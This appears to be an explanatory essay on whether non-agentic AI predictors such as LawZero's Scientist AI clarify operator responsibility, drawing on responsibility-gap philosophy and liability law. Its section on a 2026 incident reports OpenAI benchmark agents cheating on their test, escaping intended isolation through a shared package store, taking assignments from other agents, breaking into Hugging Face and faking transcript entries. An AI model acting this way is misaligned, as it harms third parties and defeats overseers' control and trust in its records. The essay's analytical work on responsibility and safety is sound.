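# Operator responsibility as a governance advantage of non-agentic AI

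## What is the argument that non-agentic AI makes responsibility clearer?

Non-agentic AI has no goals of its own and takes no actions beyond giving answers. One form is the predictor, which returns the probability that a statement is true. The leading AI companies are mostly building AI agents, which pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions over many steps. Some researchers think this is the wrong course, mainly because a highly capable agent could acquire goals that nobody intended. They and others also see an advantage for governance in non-agentic AI. If an AI only answers questions, any harm that follows comes from a human's choice, and that human can be held responsible.

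The human in question is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that queries the AI, or runs it inside a larger system, and acts on the output. Many laws use the term "deployer" or "user" instead. The developer is the organisation that builds the AI and makes it available.

### A predictor and an agent at the same task

Suppose a homeowner wants to clear the weeds from a lawn that slopes down to a neighbour's fishpond. With an AI agent, the homeowner asks for a clear lawn by Saturday and hands over a payment card. The agent compares weedkillers, orders one, books a contractor and sends instructions. The pond may never be mentioned. With a predictor, the homeowner types, "If I spray this weedkiller tonight, fish in the pond next door will die." The predictor returns a probability, say 0.4, and nothing more happens until the homeowner acts.

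Suppose the fish die either way. The homeowner with the predictor asked about the danger, read the answer and sprayed. The homeowner with the agent asked for a tidy lawn, and the agent then made a series of choices that the homeowner never saw and that ended with the fish dying. *Who is responsible for agentic AI*, from the law firm Clifford Chance, makes the general point that the further the initial human decision is from an AI system's output, the harder it is to attribute responsibility to that human.

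The example slightly favors the predictor, because this homeowner asked the right question. A homeowner who asked only whether the product kills dandelions would have learned nothing about its effect on fish.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

The leading proposal for a predictor is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a system for understanding the world, unlike agents, which act on it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a more detailed design and a mathematical case for its safety. The second paper lists requirements for preparing the training data, a central step, but gives no finished algorithm for it.

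The predictor takes a statement in ordinary language and returns a probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with the answer 0.05. More formally, a query is a pair (x, y), where x is the context and y is the statement. The answer, Q(y | x), approximates a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability an ideal reasoner would give to y after updating some prior beliefs on all the training data. Another component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements relevant to the query, much like the steps in a proof sketch. The predictor rates these statements, and the final answer averages over them. The operator can also receive them as an explanation.

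An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, and Bengio and colleagues suspect that it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation as it does so. LawZero's remedy is to sort the text before training. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results enter the dataset as facts. Everything else enters as a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, "Red is the best color" is recorded as the fact that somebody said it. If the statement makes a claim about the world, the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. The predictor is meant to learn to explain why people write threats, flattery and lies without learning to produce them.

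The other departure concerns what training rewards. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and must also predict how Brazil will do in the World Cup. The footballer can guarantee an accurate forecast by predicting defeat and then throwing the game. A predictor could learn a similar trick if training rewarded it for forecasts that came true after their release. Bengio and colleagues therefore require "consequence-invariance", which means that every update in training depends only on a fixed dataset and the prior, never on what happened because of the predictor's answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, as well as choosing among saved versions of the predictor by how well their forecasts fared in use. Later observations of an answer's effects may enter the dataset for a future training run as ordinary data. The predictor can still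 forecast the effects of its own answers when an operator asks about them. Because no training signal has favoured one effect over another, the operator should receive an estimate that isn't skewed towards bringing about a particular outcome.

Many useful tasks require action, such as searching, running tools or releasing an answer to the public. Bengio and colleagues put any agency of this kind in "explicit, auditable scaffolding code", ordinary code around a model that sends it queries and acts on its answers. Here the scaffold also applies a guardrail, a check that withholds an answer when the estimated risk of harm is too high. Putting agency in the scaffold matters for responsibility because somebody wrote the scaffold's goal and an investigator can read it, whereas a goal that training left among a network's parameters has no such author or text. An audit still requires the company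 to keep the code and the records of its use, and somebody to examine them.

The safety case itself is narrower than this design might suggest. Its central theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the chance of some serious harm above a set threshold even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group, and C_bad is the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would take many false reassurances that fit together, which is rare, and that C_bad is small because nothing in training favours that pattern.

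The theorem concerns hidden goals in the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate human misuse of an honest predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor or of several interacting predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, repeats the main limits in plain words and adds that LawZero is currently researching agentic extensions. The safety case therefore supports the claim that a harm did not begin with the AI's own aims, but deciding which human should answer for the harm requires a separate argument.

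### What "responsible" can mean

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses of "responsibility", following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. An actor can be a cause of an event, have tasks or duties that come with a role, face legal sanction for the event, or be morally responsible for it. In their account, the two sides of moral responsibility are being an author of the event and being open to moral sanction for it.

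Causal responsibility spreads widely. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause of an event if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the event. If the homeowner would have put the sprayer away on reading 0.9, then the predictor's answer of 0.4 was one of the causes of the dead fish, and so was the work of the developer who trained it. Legal and moral responsibility are different. Porter and colleagues hold that any AI system, including an agent, can have tasks but no legal or moral duties. It has no legal duties because no legal system treats it as a legal person, and no moral duties because it cannot choose to act differently. Since no AI can take the blame, the argument for predictors depends on whether some human meets the usual conditions for blame. These include control and knowledge, and Porter and colleagues note that the people who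 design, make and use AI meet them less obviously than usual.

Four further terms describe separate stages in dealing with a harm. Attribution is establishing which person or organisation is responsible for an outcome. Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or accept punishment for it. Deterrence is preventing conduct by making people expect a sanction. One can easily occur without another. The neighbour may know exactly who sprayed and still lose in court. Even if the court awards full compensation, this may not deter the next homeowner along the road, who may never hear of it.

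Liability rests on different grounds in different cases:

- Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, so the neighbour would have to show that a careful homeowner would not have sprayed.
- Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not anyone took care, so the homeowner's precautions would be no defence.
- Vicarious liability is liability for harm done by another who acts on one's behalf, as when an employer has to pay for damage that an employee does on the job.

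### The argument in six premises

The case for operator responsibility as an advantage of non-agentic AI is a chain, and each link meets its own difficulty.

| Premise | Question that tests it | What is at issue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The predictor has no goals and does not act. | Does an AI with goals of its own leave nobody responsible for the harm it does? | If people remain responsible for an AI that does have goals, the absence of goals adds less than it seems to. |
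| 2. So a human chose every harmful act that followed from its answers. | Who is responsible when the operator automates the use of a predictor? | A scaffold can turn a predictor into part of an agent, and then no human chooses each act. |
| 3. That human had control over the act and knowledge of its likely effects. | What must be proved against an operator, and does a predictor make it easier? | A query and its answer may show what the operator knew, or may show very little. |
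| 4. Investigators can identify that human. | Who is responsible when many people share in the use? Can an anonymous operator be found? | One person may ask, another decide and a third act, and some operators leave no name. |
| 5. The law can reach that human. | Can law settle who is responsible for an AI agent? Is the developer of a predictor responsible for what operators do with it? | Courts may reach the people behind agents just as well, and may look past the operator to the developer. |
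| 6. Other people know this, and it deters them. | Does clear responsibility deter misuse? | Some people expect no punishment, or do not care about it. |

If premises 1 to 3 are true, a human is morally responsible. Premise 4 adds attribution, premise 5 adds accountability and liability, and premise 6 adds deterrence. Someone can accept part of the argument and reject the rest. For example, they can consistently believe that a human is to blame for every misuse of a predictor and that the police will seldom identify that person.

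The "so" in premise 2 also draws too strong a conclusion. If the AI chose nothing, any choice was a human one, but it doesn't follow that a human chose the harm. Suppose the predictor had mistakenly put the risk to the fish at 0.01. The homeowner would still have chosen to spray, but nobody would have chosen to kill the fish, and a court applying negligence might well find that the homeowner took reasonable care. The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse and for recklessness, where the operator saw a high risk estimate and went ahead. It is weaker for honest mistakes, which LawZero's safety case does not cover either.

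### Who has argued for which part

The idea that people must answer for AI because it is an artefact owes much to Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that robots should bear no legal or moral responsibility because people own them outright and determine their goals, directly or indirectly. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* (2018), she argued that a human must therefore be accountable for the artefact's actions, and that the same human must control it.

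This is because, in Bryson's view, law keeps order mainly by dissuading people from doing wrong, and compensation is secondary. Bryson's example is the very large award against McDonald's after a customer suffered third-degree burns from its coffee. The customer did not need so much money, but a smaller sum would not have persuaded the company to serve cooler coffee. Fines and prison terms do not deter an AI system, so a penalty has to fall on a person who will feel it.

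This supports premises 3, 5 and 6. It gives no reason to prefer predictors to agents, because Bryson applies the same rule to autonomous systems and holds that whoever chooses to let one operate autonomously should pay the fine or go to jail. Bryson even thinks it quite easy to hold the people who use AI to account, easier than within ordinary human organisations, if the law requires full documentation of how developers built and trained a system and if the system logs its decisions. More recently, Bryson has been more worried about practice but has kept the principle. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency* (2026), Bryson expresses horror at ordinary users who hand passwords and credit cards to agents that no one has validated, while *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary* (2026) maintains that people can keep control.

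The preference for tools over agents is clearest in the work of Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI", which Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* defines as AI that is a controllable tool for human use and not an uncontrollable rival or replacement. Aguirre sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high capability, and counts a system as a tool if it lacks at least one of the three. This category is wider than non-agentic AI because it includes a bot that bids in auctions on its own, as well as general and capable but passive "oracles", which are close to LawZero's predictor. Aguirre wants all of them to be under meaningful human control, which means that humans do not delegate the key decisions and that, where a system does have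 autonomy, its makers can state and justify a probability that it will stay within limits.

Aguirre's essay compares Tool AI to a chainsaw and the alternative to a pet tiger, arguing that tools can be dangerous but are not inherently unsafe. Aguirre warns that a capable and loyal AI could replace the team of chemists that a malicious person would otherwise have to find, pay and persuade, and calls for strong restrictions on what developers may release to the public. Operator responsibility is therefore only part of Aguirre's answer to misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* summarises Aguirre's later essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, as a case for purpose-built tools with liability, access limits and external guardrails. *The biggest AI companies are racing to replace humans* (Donline, 2026), a supporter's blog post, reproduces an announcement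 of the project that promises an "autonomy-responsibility framework" to create market incentives for controllable tools over autonomous agents. This framework comes closest to the whole argument because it ties the design of the AI to how the law assigns responsibility.

Bengio's two papers contribute premise 1 and the idea of keeping any agency in code that people can read. They give little support to premise 6. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that some operators may deliberately deploy dangerous AI because they misjudge the risk, accept it for profit or malice, or want superintelligent machines to replace humanity, and the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter that last group.

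Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that AI produces outcomes its developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate, which puts the knowledge condition in doubt. The think tank interface bases its argument on control. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy, and interface proposes that responsibility for highly autonomous AI agents should likewise shift to developers. The argument for predictors uses the same reasoning to conclude that responsibility can stay with the operator where the operator keeps control. Yet under interface's proposal, the developer would still be responsible for harm an agent causes. The case for predictors must also show either that agents cause some harms for which nobody is responsible, or that the operator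 is a better person to hold responsible than the developer.

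## Does an AI with goals of its own leave nobody responsible for the harm it does?

A responsibility gap occurs when it seems that someone should answer for a harm, but blaming anyone would be unfair. If AI agents create such gaps, and removing their goals would close them, that is a reason to prefer AI without goals. Philosophers have debated responsibility gaps for more than twenty years, beginning with machines much simpler than today's agents.

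### Control and knowledge

On the usual view, a person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. A driver who has an unforeseeable seizure at the wheel lacks control. A host who serves walnuts to a guest with an undisclosed allergy controls what is served but doesn't know it is dangerous to the guest.

An AI agent that chooses its own means can cause harm that no person chose or knew about. Suppose a homeowner asks an agent for a clear lawn by Saturday, and it buys a weedkiller that poisons a fishpond. The homeowner did not choose the weedkiller and may not have known the agent would use one. The agent's developer did not know about the lawn or the fishpond. The agent chose the weedkiller, but it cannot deserve blame. The homeowner did decide to give the agent the job and a payment card, however, and much of the disagreement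 is about how much responsibility that decision carries.

### Two arguments for a gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer passes control to the operator by explaining in a manual what the machine will do. If a candle burns normally and sets the operator's house on fire, the operator is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

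A learning machine upsets this division because its behaviour can depend on what it has learned since it left the factory. Matthias imagines office lifts that learn by trial and error to cut waiting times. They leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. Nobody in the building gave that command. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waits will be short overall, but could not have predicted or prevented this one. The error isn't a defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible because nobody had enough control.

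In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who should stand trial if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. In this scenario, the system knew that the soldiers wanted to surrender, made no targeting error, and had its own reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

Sparrow then rules out each candidate for blame. The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. A system that learns and decides for itself can also make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow likens blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who ordered the mission accepted a risk, like one who orders artillery fire knowing that shells may land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison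 fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the order then influences its actions without determining them. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved people as human suffering does.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not control them, but are too young to be responsible for what they do. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that deploying autonomous weapons would be unethical.

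Matthias argues that a machine's unpredictability is enough to create a responsibility gap. Sparrow accepts that an officer remains responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, and finds a gap only when the machine acts on goals of its own. Removing an AI's goals should therefore do more to address Sparrow's worry than Matthias's.

### What compensation leaves out

Part of the problem has a fairly simple legal remedy. Danaher points out in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that strict liability, vicarious liability or a public insurance fund could compensate victims even if no one is to blame. Danaher is more concerned with a "retribution gap", which these measures would not fill.

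Danaher argues that when people suffer a harm, they look for someone who deserves punishment. He cites experiments by the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley in which people punished in proportion to blame even when they said they favoured deterrence. In his view, robots will cause more harm as they do more, but they will not deserve punishment because they lack the mental capacities for it. Their makers often won't deserve it either, because they neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored it, and in a large team each person's share of control is small. In those cases, people will want to punish someone, but nobody will deserve it.

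Danaher admits that a strict believer in retribution need not mind such a gap, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. The danger is that public anger will fall on a scapegoat. Danaher also says that no gap would arise if robots were little more than tools, because the people controlling them would take the blame. This is close to the argument for predictors. Danaher's later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are welcome.

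### The case that someone is always answerable

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) accepts that responsibility requires control and argues that the commander who deploys the robot has it. Himmelreich defines a person as controlling an outcome if they can give an order that, in all relevantly similar situations, would bring the outcome about, and the outcome would not occur without the order. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander does not control whether it bombs one particular column of soldiers, because in slightly different circumstances the same order would have led it elsewhere. But the commander does control the broader outcome that the drone flies and bombs some target or none. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and controlling it means controlling the risk.

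Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer whose machine picks one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which of them dies but is plainly responsible for the death. The comparison is imperfect because one of the two victims is certain to die, whereas the drone may return without harming anybody. The officer's control over the drone's probabilistic outcome therefore amounts to control over whether to launch it, which Sparrow never denied the officer had. Himmelreich and Sparrow still disagree about whether launching the drone makes the officer responsible for what it then does.

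Himmelreich thinks a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible for the harm it does in a limited sense, called answerability, which does not require blame. If a mountain rescue leader sends rangers after an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die, the leader must explain the decision and perhaps apologise, even if it was reasonable. Himmelreich also says that commanders can know the risk, because anyone can foresee mistakes and armed forces will test their weapons and tell commanders how often they fail. This argument works well for a drone that occasionally misidentifies a target, but less well for behaviour that no test had suggested. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk that the commander took.

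Others reject the gap more broadly. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard disagrees with both those who would halt AI because of the gap and those who hope to bridge it, because both assume that technology has created one. Kiener (2025) accepts that the best-performing AI systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand, but argues that they leave an abundance of responsible people. Danaher's point about large teams is a good reply to Kiener, since fifty engineers may each bear a little responsibility without any of them deserving a punishment that matches the harm.

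One can also admit that nobody is to blame and call the harm an accident. Matthias does this with a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, while radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, but Matthias sees no responsibility gap. A defender of the gap can answer that a sandstorm doesn't choose anything, whereas Sparrow's aircraft selected its victims for reasons that would have made a human pilot a war criminal. This seems to me the strongest argument for a gap, and it depends on the AI having goals.

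### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an evaluation group. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

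OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Under the instructions, each agent had to use one specified vulnerability and would fail if it got in any other way. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

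The agents were looking for clues about how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. METR understands that OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day another ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise to 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

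The human instructions did not call for any of this, and many of the agents' later assignments came from other agents. One coordinator sent hundreds, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Over 90% of 533 agents already on the board before the attack quickly joined in, and METR found that agents did so despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. This is about as close as a real case has come to Sparrow's example, because the machines chose a target that no person had picked.

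This case is a weaker example of a responsibility gap than it first appears, because people made several decisions that mattered. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that block hacking requests, and METR thinks the filters would likely have stopped many of the agents' actions. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and by OpenAI's account, a model first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June. Anyone at OpenAI who knew these facts in early July, or should have known them, had reason to expect trouble of roughly this kind, whereas the lift manufacturer in Matthias's example had no comparable warning.

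It is harder to tell whether anyone was at fault. A finding of negligence would depend on how well the safeguards worked and how the behaviour arose in training, and the agreed scope of the investigation excluded both. The agents had also learned to fake entries in their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained fake entries, all apparently small tests, but the technique could make it harder to attribute a future harm.

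OpenAI accepted the task of explaining what had happened. It gave the investigators more than a thousand transcripts and published its own findings on 26 August, the same day as the outside reports (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This is roughly what Himmelreich means by answerability. Accepting blame or paying for the damage would be a further step, and how far the law can require either is a separate question.

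### Does removing the goals close the gap?

A predictor on its own would not have attacked Hugging Face, because it would not have gone looking for credentials or recruited other predictors. If it really has no goals of its own, Sparrow's argument barely applies to it. Sparrow says that something with little or no autonomy can play only a causal part in an outcome, and that the person who put it in that position is responsible, if anyone is.

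Matthias's argument is different, because one of his four examples is a system that only classifies. It examines microscope images of lung biopsies and reports whether they contain cancer cells. Its designers made false negatives very unlikely and accepted more false positives in return, so some healthy patients will hear that they have cancer. Matthias thinks the programmer cannot justly be held responsible for such an error if the system's limits were known beforehand. Requiring a specialist to confirm each diagnosis would not help, because the system is meant for remote areas without one.

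Sparrow mentions in passing a similar case, in which a fighter pilot makes the final decision to fire but relies on an AI that labels aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, Sparrow doubts that the pilot is responsible for the result. In both examples the AI has no goal and takes no action, yet it is still unclear who should answer for the harm.

LawZero's predictor would avoid some of the problems that Matthias raised. It does not learn by trial and error in use, so it does not have to make mistakes to improve, and its developer can test the same version that operators will query. But nobody can check its parameters the way a programmer checks code, and operators will consult it mainly on questions it can answer better than they can, where they are least able to notice an error.

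Under Himmelreich's definition, a responsibility gap exists only if something that can form beliefs, decide and act does a thing for which a human would have been responsible. A predictor arguably does not decide or act, so this definition also suggests that its harmful errors would be accidents, like floods, and would not create a responsibility gap. This may make the errors less troubling philosophically, but it does not reduce the harm to a patient who receives a false diagnosis.

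### Three operators at the pond

When someone uses an AI to do harm deliberately, the case for blaming them is no stronger if the AI is a predictor rather than an agent. Suppose the homeowner with the weedkiller hates the neighbour, asks a predictor which product is most likely to kill the fish, gets a correct answer and sprays. The homeowner had control and knowledge, and so is to blame. But a homeowner who told an AI agent to kill the fish would be just as much to blame, because the agent would be carrying out the homeowner's own plan.

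Suppose a careless homeowner wants only a clear lawn, reads a correct estimate of 0.4 for the risk to the fish, and sprays anyway. The homeowner is again to blame, this time for recklessness. The predictor left the choice to a human who knew the risk. If the homeowner had used an agent instead, anyone blaming them would have to argue from the decision to hand over the job, as Himmelreich does. The predictor's advantage disappears if the homeowner never asks about the fish, or if code acts on the answers without anyone reading them.

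Suppose the predictor gives the mistaken estimate of 0.01 to a careful homeowner, who also checks the label and waits for a still day. When the fish die, the homeowner meets the control condition but not the knowledge condition. The developer would be to blame if it had trained the predictor carelessly or hidden a known weakness. If the developer was careful too, and published the predictor's error rates, nobody may be to blame.

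It can be difficult even to establish that the prediction was wrong. If the correct probability was 0.01, about one lawn in a hundred would still end in dead fish, and this may have been such a case. Because one outcome isn't enough to tell, an investigator would have to compare many similar predictions with their outcomes.

Himmelreich would say that the careful homeowner still owes the neighbour an explanation and perhaps an apology. The same is true of someone who deploys an agent with equal care, so the predictor has no advantage in answerability here. Better predictors would make fewer such errors, but they would also give operators better reason to rely on an answer without checking it, so an operator would be harder to blame when the answer was wrong.

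## Can law settle who is responsible for an AI agent?

Legislatures can pass a law that names who must answer for a harm, even if philosophers still disagree about responsibility gaps. California has long held owners liable for dog bites, even if the dog had never bitten anyone and the owner had no reason to expect it. If a similar rule can name a responsible human for every AI agent, the argument for predictors is much weaker, because clear responsibility would no longer depend on how developers build the AI. Several such rules already exist or are before lawmakers, though some do less than they appear to.

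### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

The excuse would have rested on an intervening cause. To win a negligence case, an injured person must connect the defendant's carelessness to the injury, and an independent event in between can break that connection. If a builder leaves a ladder against a house and a burglar climbs it, the builder can argue that the burglar's decision caused the theft. A developer or operator might make the same argument about an AI agent's decision. According to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, no court had yet tested this defence. An earlier analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy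 and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), doubted that it would have succeeded anyway.

The defendant keeps every other defence. The statute expressly allows evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether others were at fault. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about the AI system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) quotes their objection, and the Senate later added the clause that preserves these defences.

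The California Assembly's analysis gives the example of a fictional company, XYZ Corp., that sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To cut costs, the company skips several recommended safety protocols and does not properly test how the software handles construction zones. When a car reaches an unmarked road closure, the software misreads it and accelerates, and the car severely injures a pedestrian.

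The pedestrian has to prove four things:

- XYZ owed the public a duty to make its product reasonably safe.
- XYZ breached that duty, because a reasonable company would have tested for road closures.
- The breach caused the injury, since the accident would not have happened without the defective software and road closures are a foreseeable part of driving.
- The pedestrian suffered losses, such as medical bills and lost wages.

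XYZ may reply that the carmaker shares the fault because it fitted no manual override, and the court would then reduce the pedestrian's award in proportion. But XYZ can no longer argue that the software's "decision" to accelerate was an independent cause.

XYZ was careless in this example. If it had instead followed every recommended protocol, and the car had accelerated for a reason that no reasonable test would have revealed, the pedestrian could not prove a breach of duty. AB 316 would not help, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said clearly that the bill does not alter the basis for liability. The pedestrian might still sue under strict product liability, if a court accepts that the software is a product, but that claim doesn't depend on AB 316.

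The California Assembly's analysis describes the bill as a way to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, yet the statute lets them present evidence about foreseeability. A defendant who can't argue that the agent acted on its own can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, often with the same evidence. Courts will have to decide how much of the barred defense defendants can still use by presenting it as an argument about foreseeability.

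AB 316 does not distinguish between agents and predictors. Its definition of AI covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and the committee expected it to include search engines. A homeowner who sprayed a lawn after reading a predictor's answer also could not blame the predictor's autonomy, but would have little reason to try, since the homeowner did the spraying.

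### Treating the agent as an employee

Vicarious liability goes further than AB 316 because it can make people pay when they did nothing wrong. An employer must pay for a delivery driver's carelessness even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver well.

One could treat a company that runs an AI agent in the same way. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar comparison at a Senate hearing in September 2026. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him suggesting that someone replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the long reports on the Hugging Face attack. In Ohm's view, the result would read like a criminal indictment that included the defendant's confession.

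The law cannot easily make that substitution. An employer is vicariously liable for a wrong the employee committed, but an AI has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it cannot commit a wrong. A court or legislature could get around this by asking whether the act would have been wrongful if a human had done it.

The employee must also have been acting within the scope of the job. A driver who speeds to finish a delivery round is still doing the employer's work, but one who uses the van to rob a bank usually isn't. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked whether the owners of a rogue AI would claim that it had acted outside the scope of its duties. A court could reasonably decide either way about OpenAI's agents, which attacked a company that had nothing to do with their assignment, but did so to pass a test that OpenAI had set.

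A third difficulty is that vicarious liability seems to avoid the question of control but partly depends on it. People who hire an independent contractor usually do not have to pay for the contractor's wrongs, and courts tell contractors from employees largely by asking whether the hirer controls how they do the work. An AI agent that chooses its own means looks more like a contractor. The homeowner who asked for a clear lawn by Saturday and left the rest to the agent could make this argument to the neighbour whose fish died.

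The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI did not rely on vicarious liability. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about flights to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot wrongly said that Moffatt could pay full fare and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, who wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from "a static page or a chatbot".

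Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had been negligent, because it failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The case was easy because the chatbot was answering questions on the airline's own site about the airline's own fares. Other courts do not have to follow the decision, since it came from a small-claims tribunal. The chatbot took no action beyond giving a wrong answer that a customer relied on, and in that respect it resembled a predictor more than an agent.

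### Naming the payer in advance

A victim who sues for negligence may have to work out which of several companies was careless. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task.

Nuclear power also involves many companies, including reactor designers, builders, fuel suppliers and maintenance firms. But under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the plant operator alone is liable for damage from a nuclear accident, with narrow exceptions. Lawyers call this "channelling" liability. The victim doesn't have to show that the operator was careless. If a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, the operator still pays, and can generally recover the money from the supplier only if their contract expressly allows it. In return, the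 conventions let countries cap what the operator owes. They also require the operator to carry insurance or other financial security.

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 achieves much the same result in a different way. A supplier can still be legally liable, but the plant operator's insurance also covers the supplier, so the money comes from the same place whoever was at fault. If an accident costs more than the site's private insurance covers, every operator of a large reactor in the country must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. For the most serious accidents, the operator must also give up most of its defences, which makes its liability strict in practice.

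A legislature could do the same for AI agents, for example by making whoever runs an agent pay for the harm it does, even if the cause was a hidden flaw in the model. The victim would need to prove only that the agent caused the harm and who was running it, not that anyone was at fault.

However, nuclear channelling works under unusual conditions. A country has few nuclear plants, and nobody may run one without a licence and insurance. The plant operator also has trained staff on site who control the reactor, so the rule mostly assigns liability to the party already in control. A student who downloads an open-weight model and runs it as an agent has no licence or insurance, and might have trouble paying for even minor damage. A legislature could instead channel liability to developers, who have more money. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026),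 Ohm encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable. But that would give up the idea that the operator should be responsible.

### Crimes that require intent

These rules are of little use in criminal cases. AB 316 applies only to civil cases, and an insurer can pay a victim but can't take on the operator's criminal punishment. For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove what the defendant intended or knew, and an AI agent can do the forbidden act when no human has that intent or knowledge.

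Under the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), for example, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or went beyond the access they had. Department of Justice guidance, which Johnson quotes, also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised.

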